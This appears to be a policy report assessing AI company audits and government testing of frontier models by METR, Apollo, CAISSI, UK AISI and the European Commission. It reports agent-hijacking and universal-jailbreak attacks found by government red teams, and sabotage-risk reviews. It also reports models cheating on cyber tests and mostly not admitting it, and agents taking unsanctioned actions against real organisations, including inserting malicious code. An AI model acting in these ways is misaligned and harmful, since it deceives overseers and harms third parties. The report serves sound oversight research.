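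Anthropic's terms for embedded evaluators seem to be the best of the four for readers. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto. Amodei had said in September that Anthropic would redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but would not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company whose first proposal reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expected redactions to be political and commercial decisions.

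The first big test came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

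Both Amodei and his critics could claim support from this. Anthropic did not block the conclusions, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how much is missing. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also plausible, because a detailed account of how one company speeds up its research would help the others do the same. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers can't examine it to judge for themselves.

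A few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders may have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but should not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can work out which evaluators are competent, and a company gains less from hiring a friendly one. Cotra also thinks most of the safety claims companies make are too vague to verify, so outside investigators would do more good by producing new evidence. The November report falls short of Cotra's standard for transparency, because it told the public what METR thinks but gave little means of judging whether METR is right.

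Payment varies too. METR takes no money from developers, but Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture to embed evaluators as well. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't own a stake in the company or depend on it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic also said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but its evaluation team may feel less secure. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which is easier if customers think the models are safe.

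### Does an invited auditor criticise its host?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best available evidence, because METR has published several and the company kept inviting it back.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR read the unredacted report and an internal critique by another Anthropic team. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems, and the published version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how easily it would notice a model's bad intentions.

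Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the hidden material affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions reasonable, though Anthropic added some detail about the differences between its models at METR's request. This kind of review is useful because it gives readers, who can't see the missing text, an assessment from someone who has seen it.

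Later reviews were harsher. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI doing AI research in another Anthropic report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models had been low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

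METR published its criticism in May, and by August Anthropic was giving it more access than before. So Anthropic, at least, didn't stop inviting METR after a bad review. But these were disagreements about reasoning and thresholds, and METR still agreed in November that the risk was low. Nobody knows whether the arrangement would last if METR decided that a profitable model was too dangerous to sell.

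Companies have also invited auditors in after incidents. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced plans for METR to review two of the company's incidents. In September, OpenAI proposed a voluntary system for reporting incidents, with outside auditors for the more complex cases.

In some ways an incident is easier to audit than a company. The auditor knows what happened and roughly when, and a victim may have records that the developer can't edit. In the Hugging Face case, METR published its methods but not its code or the prompts it gave to AI models. Cotra thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret it about as well as she can. But the auditor starts only after the company or the victim has noticed something. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that he welcomed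 public disclosure by the companies but didn't think it was enough, because it depended on their goodwill.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to embed evaluators with employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. It will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. That question breaks down into four claims:

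- training did not reward models for subverting their developers;
- demanding tests don't provoke them into it;
- they haven't tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them;
- their reasoning would give them away if they did.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will also list the questions it couldn't assess. If OpenAI redacts confidential evidence, Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions.

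The rule about interviews is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from office rumours, and a careful auditor would want a second source anyway. But it also gives the company some control over what auditors learn from its staff, which Chiodo considers the most valuable information they can get. An engineer's remark will probably be most useful as a hint about which records to ask for.

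METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It will set its own priorities and run its own experiments, but within one training run and the access limits that OpenAI has agreed to. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will instead help to monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but an auditor that its client might buy is in an odd position.

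Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and approves of all four choices, but he doesn't think they fulfil Altman's promise. OpenAI gives assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. An assessor whose access was chosen for a particular question is less likely to find a problem nobody thought to ask about than an employee, who can wander around, overhear that something is wrong and look into it. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitment under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but didn't mention Altman's promise. He hopes the first phase will lead to something fuller. According to Mowshowitz, former safety researchers at OpenAI have called the conditions unacceptable.

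### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

So far, evidence about AI auditors comes from a handful of cases, mostly involving METR. We have to look to factory audits for an experiment on how an audit's terms affect the auditor's honesty.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules were stricter than any that AI auditors face today. Gujarat's auditors, for example, needed a licence and couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

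The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly selected about half of 473 plants to follow new rules for two years. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to those plants instead of letting the plants choose, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Engineers later repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

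Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). In the repeat measurements, the figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference wasn't only due to some firms being more honest than others.

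Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show exactly how much each one contributed.

Central payment would be the easiest of these changes to copy in AI, since it mainly requires someone to set up a fund, but it might not achieve much by itself. METR already takes no payment, and it still says that needing good relationships with the companies affects its work. Gujarat's auditors under the new rules had nothing to gain from pleasing a plant, because the plant couldn't hire them again. If AI developers stop paying auditors but still choose them, the auditors will keep some incentive to please them.

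Random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors to choose from. Gujarat had plenty of qualified firms, but only a few organisations can do this kind of work on a frontier model. If there are three candidates and one has a conflict of interest, only two are left to draw from. A new auditor would also spend its first weeks learning how the company's systems work. Whether a law should assign auditors depends on how companies and the state should divide the work, but assignment would be hard to do well until there are more auditors.

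Repeat measurements are harder still, because they depend on having a standard. An engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. In AI, a second team could rerun an automated test, and perhaps should do so routinely. But much of METR's work at Anthropic was weighing ambiguous evidence, and two honest auditors could easily disagree about it. Giving the same records to two auditors who don't talk to each other would at least show how much their conclusions depend on the auditor. Anthropic may object to this, because it would have to share its secrets with both.

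The plants presumably cut their emissions because honest reports went to a regulator that could punish them, whereas under the accord they go to a committee of the company's own board. The Gujarat results are therefore stronger evidence that better terms would make AI audits truthful than that they would make the models safer.

### Who counts as independent

Critics of today's AI auditors object mainly to who they are. Besides the personal ties between METR and the companies, Curi reports complaints about its staff's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has long treated AI as a serious danger. Friends at a laboratory might make an evaluator lenient, while a strong belief in the danger might make it alarmist. Someone could easily be both, alarmed about AI in general but lenient towards the one company they regard as responsible.

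The writer SE Gyges makes the fullest version of the case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), which concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR's refusal of cash means less than it seems to, because the tokens it accepts are the companies' main product and could be worth millions of dollars.

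Gyges also points out that METR recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme's money came from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone understood from the start where the money would go, but admits having no proof.

METR says that it accepts no compensation for its assessments and uses the free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. That partly answers the objection about money, but not the one about friendships. METR's best defence is probably its published criticism of Anthropic, some of which appeared after Gyges wrote.

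Gyges has a stronger argument, which is that METR has too few people and too little power to supervise Anthropic. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks do about six months of one person's work, which may be enough to study one question but not to monitor a company. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave. Anthropic could end METR's access at any time.

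Embedding auditors in a company could also weaken their independence over time. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy staff drinks on Friday nights, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors might help, but those who leave would take their knowledge of the company with them.

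Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them. Under the accord, a developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope that leaves out the main risks, and publish a favourable report. It would have kept its promise as fully as a developer that opened everything to a demanding auditor.

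Desai has a stake in the matter, but OpenAI's agreements illustrate her point. Apollo's work and Goodfire's have very different purposes and audiences, yet OpenAI counts both towards the same commitment. Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships before work begins, and undergo independent reviews of their quality. Brundage and colleagues want similar disclosure, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

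Accreditation would probably help most with competence. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and professional auditors know different things, and that neither group can automatically assess everything. But accreditation would do much less to make auditors candid while companies still choose them. The Gujarat auditors who reported that 7% of plants were over the limit were all licensed.

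## Government agencies as evaluators

A public agency doesn't sell models or need a developer to hire it again, so it avoids the pressures that most often distort self-checks and invited audits. Supporters of government testing add that officials have a duty to the public, that the law can give them powers no auditor has, and that governments have secret information relevant to the results. Each of these points is true of some agency, but the American, British and European bodies that check frontier models differ so much that a government test is weak evidence until one knows which government ran it and how.

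### The case for public evaluation

An official at a testing agency earns the same salary whether or not a model goes on sale. The AI Security Institute argued in 2024 that outside evaluators often get their legitimacy from having no conflict of interest, including when they choose which risks to test for.

But governments want their own country's AI industry to win. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a system for testing models' hacking abilities. In the same order, he refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and promised to enhance American "global AI dominance".

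An intelligence agency may also want to use the models it judges. In May, The Next Web reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had blacklisted the company. A month later, the order let the NSA's director decide which models are powerful enough for special handling. Breaking into foreign computers is part of the NSA's job, so a model that is good at it is useful to the agency as well as dangerous. The NSA is therefore probably better at recognising this ability, but possibly less keen for developers to remove it.

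Still, national advantage seems a weaker pressure than a sales target. A government with several leading developers can delay one of them without the country falling behind, but a company that delays its only new model has nothing else to launch.

Officials also answer to legislators and courts, which gives the public some way to hold them to account. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that the hope is to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" who serve the public. But the same chain of command lets politicians pressure the testers. Allen (2026) makes this argument in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, a non-profit that is suing the administration. Allen accuses the administration of using its regulatory power to pit companies against one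 another and of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology.

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in August 2026 a federal court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, but that in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Neither designation was a safety evaluation, but a developer that has clashed with the government has reason to wonder what officials would do with a bad test result, while one on good terms with the president may hope they would interpret it leniently.

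The simplest argument for government evaluators is that a legislature can give an agency the right to see a model, make false answers punishable and let officials stop a sale. The American and British testing bodies have none of these powers, so they depend on developers' consent, much as METR does.

Official reviews can also be slow. The American order allows up to 30 days for a review, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this may not be long enough to identify the risks. Full expert red teaming can take several weeks, so one thorough test could use most of that time and leave the developer little time to fix problems.

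A government can use its intelligence about attackers to interpret test results, but outsiders can't check conclusions that rely on that intelligence. The Congressional Research Service adds that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

These objections concern different things. An agency needs the power to obtain a model, the skill to test it, and the freedom to publish what it finds. It can easily have one of these without the others, which the word "government" obscures.

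### CAISSI's history

The American testing centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus from safety research to standards and national security. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

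The new priorities also changed the centre's agreements with developers. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, the centre renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic before adding three more developers in May 2026. Meta was not among the five. NIST said the agreements allow testing in classified settings and that specialists from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. This gives a small centre access to expertise it lacks. The centre had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but that total doesn't show how thorough they were or what they found.

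Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, doubts that the centre is independent of the industry, partly because it describes itself as the companies' "primary point of contact" in the government. That phrase alone is weak evidence, because Britain's institute also calls itself a constructive partner to developers and still publishes results they must have disliked.

The turnover of the centre's directors is more worrying. In April 2026, the White House pushed out Collin Burns four days into the job. Burns had left a research job at Anthropic, given up valuable stock and moved across the country to become director. The Next Web reports that the reason was Burns's connection with Anthropic, which the administration was fighting at the time. The connection could pose a conflict of interest, since the centre tests Anthropic's models. But it was already known when the government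 hired Burns, and most of the centre's qualified candidates have a similar background. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

In early May, The New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order on reviewing AI models before release. Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version in private on 2 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR considered the order's voluntary scheme a workable starting point.

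Under the order, national security agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Nothing in the order can be read as creating a compulsory licence.

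The scheme covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The order also doesn't mention CAISI. It requires the lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, which is a modest role for the department with the government's main AI testing team. (According to a later Reuters report, the centre does play a part in the resulting framework.)

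The scheme may be less voluntary in practice than its text suggests. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, and The Next Web reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to more companies. A developer might agree to a review because it expects trouble if it refuses. Pressure of this kind would give the government more access, but it is a poor substitute for a legal power because the company can't know in advance what officials may demand, and the public can't tell what they demanded.

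About a week after the order, Hsiao (2026) relayed a report that the Trump administration had told the centre to stop publishing assessments of what leading models can do (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The centre was still not publishing its research in November.

An agency that publishes nothing doesn't give clean reports either. If a new model goes on sale and the centre is silent, it may have tested the model and found nothing, found a danger that the developer then fixed, found one that the developer ignored, or never received the model at all. In the earlier formula, h is zero for the public, and the centre's work doesn't change a reader's estimate of the danger, though it may still make the model safer.

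The Associated Press compares this with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyses the data and shares it with the public. The comparison is a little unfair because, unlike crash data, a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers may help an attacker. But that is a reason to withhold only the details. Britain's institute has continued to publish general results about the cyber abilities of leading American models, so it is hard to see why the American centre couldn't do the same.

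The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary scheme. In early August the White House announced that it had met the deadline, but the framework remained secret. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests assess whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement between the two sides. On 30 October, the government said it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none.

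The government did have to provide an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another record is a draft executive order from 24 May, three days after Trump refused to sign the earlier one. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release.

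The oldest of those messages is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving early users while still writing the rules. This gives some support to Allen's claim that the executive branch now chooses which customers get access. It gives less support to Allen's claim that the executive also chooses which companies may release their products, because clearing a hospital for early access is a smaller power than approving a public launch.

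The government withholds the framework mainly because it says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is plausible for the test questions or the threshold, but less plausible for the terms on which a company takes part. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a sensible compromise in which NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and officials with security clearance would still make the final decisions.

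In October, Reuters relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). According to the report, the commerce secretary had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre, which would have been around April, when the centre lost Burns. By November, the White House had also asked the centre's staff for the informal reports mentioned earlier.

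Nobody has produced evidence that the White House has altered or muted the centre's findings to please the industry, as critics fear. But an altered finding would be very hard to detect while the centre publishes nothing, because there is no public version to compare with the staff's original. Informal reporting makes detection even harder because it doesn't leave a record, as a formal instruction would, that Congress or a court might later obtain.

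Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders nearer to where decisions are made. This is a reasonable argument about influence, since a tester whose warnings reach the president within a day may do more good than one whose excellent reports nobody in power reads. But it doesn't address the critics' worry about what the public gets to hear. By November the centre had no permanent director and still only $10 million a year, so the hoped-for benefits had not yet arrived.

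### Flaws that government testers found

The American centre's best-documented success dates from July 2025, when OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and use a computer for a customer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre studied the system through early access and then attacked the released version.

The centre's team found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed. The team at first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where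 they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The team first concluded that the two bugs it had found were harmless. Discovering the real danger required persistence and an understanding of both ordinary computer security and the weaknesses of AI agents. The team also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search. A small public body found a danger that the company had missed despite knowing the product best.

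The British institute's work with OpenAI that summer was longer. From May to August 2025, it attacked the safeguards that were supposed to keep ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping anyone make biological weapons. OpenAI supplied:

- prototypes of its safeguards;
- versions of the models with some guardrails removed;
- its internal policy on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations.

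The two teams met roughly once a week. The institute would find a weakness, OpenAI would fix it, and the institute would try again. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on nearly any harmful request. Others described gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful material through without triggering moderation. OpenAI retrained some of its filters and changed how it enforced its policies. By the end, the institute could find a universal attack only with sophisticated techniques, and its attempts triggered so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

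OpenAI had switched off its account-banning system during the tests, and the institute had information that no outsider would have. Some of the flaws would therefore have been very hard for a criminal to find. Giving testers these advantages is reasonable because they have only a few months, while the attackers they stand in for may have years.

These cases are good evidence that government teams can have the skill, but weaker evidence about what happens when acting on a finding would cost the developer a lot of money. Fixing a security flaw in a day costs a company little and protects its own customers, so the developer's interests and the public's nearly coincided. Neither agency had to tell OpenAI that a profitable model was too dangerous to sell. OpenAI also chose which collaborations to write about, although the AI Security Institute gave its side in *How we’re working with frontier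 AI developers to improve model security* and NIST gave CAISI's in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*.

The cases also complicate the argument for compulsory access. OpenAI built special configurations for the British team and gave it more than most lawmakers would think to require. A company forced to admit inspectors might provide only what the law lists and answer questions through its lawyers. The counterargument is that companies can withdraw voluntary access whenever they choose.

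### Britain's institute

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to a minister, just as CAISI answers to the commerce secretary. It narrowed its remit when it changed its name in early 2025, but it still studies more than weapons and hacking. It has published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, and it compares the models that anyone can download with the best closed ones. It found that the leading downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It did not need any developer's permission for this comparison.

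Its record of publishing on closed models in 2026 is the clearest contrast with the American centre.

| Published in 2026 | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges and simulated multi-step attacks | A step up from earlier models, especially on the multi-step attacks |
| May | A newer version of Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges (simulated networks that a model has to break into) | Completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 |
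| July | Five frontier models, tested for cheating on cyber tasks | All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked |
| September | GPT-6 Astra in simulated work | Tampered with software that others would install, without permission, more often than earlier OpenAI models |
| By early December | GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the institute's hardest cyber range | Both beat it |

The results come from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, its list of publications, and three news reports: Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026), Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026), and Kovacs's *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026).

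Ten attempts are few, but one success among them is enough to prove that the model can do a dangerous task. Showing that a model rarely succeeds takes many more attempts. If a model had failed all ten, its true success rate could still have been as high as about 26% at 95% confidence (because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05), which is high enough to be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. The institute's published successes are therefore stronger evidence than its published failures would be.

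The cheating study also affects how to read the other rows, since cheating can inflate a score, as it did in METR's test of GPT-5.4. The AI Security Institute gives examples from other researchers' tests, such as models that searched for the scoring function or looked up existing solutions online. It therefore does some of the reviewing by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. This manual review can give readers some reassurance, and it is another reason official testing is slow.

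An agency that runs tests quickly can still fall behind if models outgrow its tests faster than it can build new ones. The institute's cyber ranges show this problem. In spring it had two, and by May one model had completed both. The institute then built a harder range, and two models beat it. Once every new model passes a test, the test can no longer show which models are more dangerous.

In a test on 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave AI agents a cyber challenge involving GitHub. It had turned off the filters against misuse and given the agents internet access, because a real attacker would have it. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), an agent acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the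 rest. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, counts 19 actions outside the task across tests of seven models. In the most serious one, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

This happened a week after OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face break-in, so the institute had recent warning of what agents might do. Government evaluators can evidently make the same mistakes as companies. In one respect this case was worse, because the institute had given its agents internet access, while OpenAI's agents had to find their own way online.

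The AI Security Institute handled the aftermath of the incident well. The incident was public within ten days, and the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most of its work at the start of October. This response is good evidence of candour, but the country's main evaluator had gone about two months without running its most important cyber tests.

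In late September, news reports suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic would not let the institute test their new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute has no power to compel them, and a company that refuses doesn't have to give a reason.

The institute published its finding about GPT-6 Astra three days after Kelly's article, and by December it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra too, so it could still examine at least some of OpenAI's models. Once a model is on sale, the institute can test it as any customer can. But customers usually get the version with safeguards on, and if the institute finds a danger after release, other people can already use the model.

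The institute deserves some credit for publishing its September finding when it did. It depends on OpenAI's goodwill and had just heard that it might lose that goodwill, but it still told the public that OpenAI's new model was worse in one respect than its predecessors. Invited auditors in a similar position have admitted to softening what they publish. The institute's staff can probably be blunt more easily because they are paid by the government and would still have jobs if OpenAI stopped cooperating.

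### The European Commission's powers

The Commission is the only one of the three bodies that can demand access to a model. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the change. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

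The act lets developers release a model without prior approval. The Commission normally begins by asking for documents and information. If those don't settle whether the company has complied, or if the Commission is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The Commission can request access to the model through its programming interface, or to the source code, and can fine a company that refuses. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

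In theory, this is the power Britain's institute lacked in September. A company could still leave the European market or release its best models there late, but it would give up many customers.

The first serious use of these powers may concern the summer's break-ins. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

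Some lawyers argue that the act doesn't cover the break-ins, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in seems to fit this exemption well, since it was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. Testing in real-world conditions isn't exempt, but that exception seems to be meant for deliberate trials, and OpenAI had meant to keep its test inside a sandbox.

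The act arguably also covers models before they are released. It requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it lists a model's development as one source of those risks. A company that already sells such models in Europe might therefore have to explain how it contains the next one. It would also be strange if a law about dangerous AI covered a model that helps a customer hack into a company, but not one that hacks into a company by itself during a test. The law may still have that gap, however, and a court may have to decide.

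If the lawyers are right, the exemption leaves a serious gap. The Commission, the only agency with real powers, could evaluate the finished model in great detail but would have no authority over its training, even if there were an accident. Models are least understood during training, and their safeguards may be switched off then.

Europe also has an interest in gaining an advantage. The Next Web reported in May that the EU was demanding access to Mythos for European cyber defence. An evaluator that also wants to use a model may find it hard to separate that request from its request to evaluate the model. Both companies under inquiry are American, and a finding against them would persuade more people if the Commission published its evidence.

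### Access, skill and freedom to publish

| Agency | Power to obtain a model | Skill to test it | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | None in law; five developers have agreed to take part and can withdraw | Shown in 2025; it has lost staff and two directors since | Very little, after reported orders to stop |
| NSA, under the June 2026 order | None under the order; up to 30 days' access if the developer agrees | Probably strong on cyberattacks, but outsiders can't check | Almost none, because the tests are classified |
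| UK AISI | None | The strongest public record of the four | Considerable; it has published findings that embarrassed developers, and its own accident |
| European Commission | Yes, backed by fines and market restrictions | Little public record so far; it can appoint outside experts | Some, but it has to protect trade secrets |

No agency has all three. Britain's institute can tell the public a good deal about the models it gets, but it can't make sure it gets the ones that matter. The Commission is in roughly the opposite position. It has a strong legal power to demand models, but if its testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, they will produce a misleadingly clean report. Help from the company's own staff would reduce that risk, but a company under investigation may not cooperate fully.

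The American agencies probably have better access than the table suggests, because refusing this White House would be risky for a developer. They can also draw on the intelligence services. The American system may well be the best of the three for people inside the government who want to know whether a model is dangerous, but it is currently the worst for everyone else.

Each agency would also find some of these things easier to gain than others. Skill takes years to build, and a power to demand models requires legislation, which a court may then read narrowly. Freedom to publish is easier to gain and just as easy to lose. CAISSI stopped issuing public reports in 2026 without any change in the law, and could presumably resume the same way.

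## Whether industry checks reassure the public

One purpose of the White House accord was to reassure the public. Rugaber and colleagues describe the meeting that produced it as "aimed at addressing Americans' fears about the technology". In the text that Webindia123 quotes, each company takes responsibility for safe development that also "builds trust with customers and the public".

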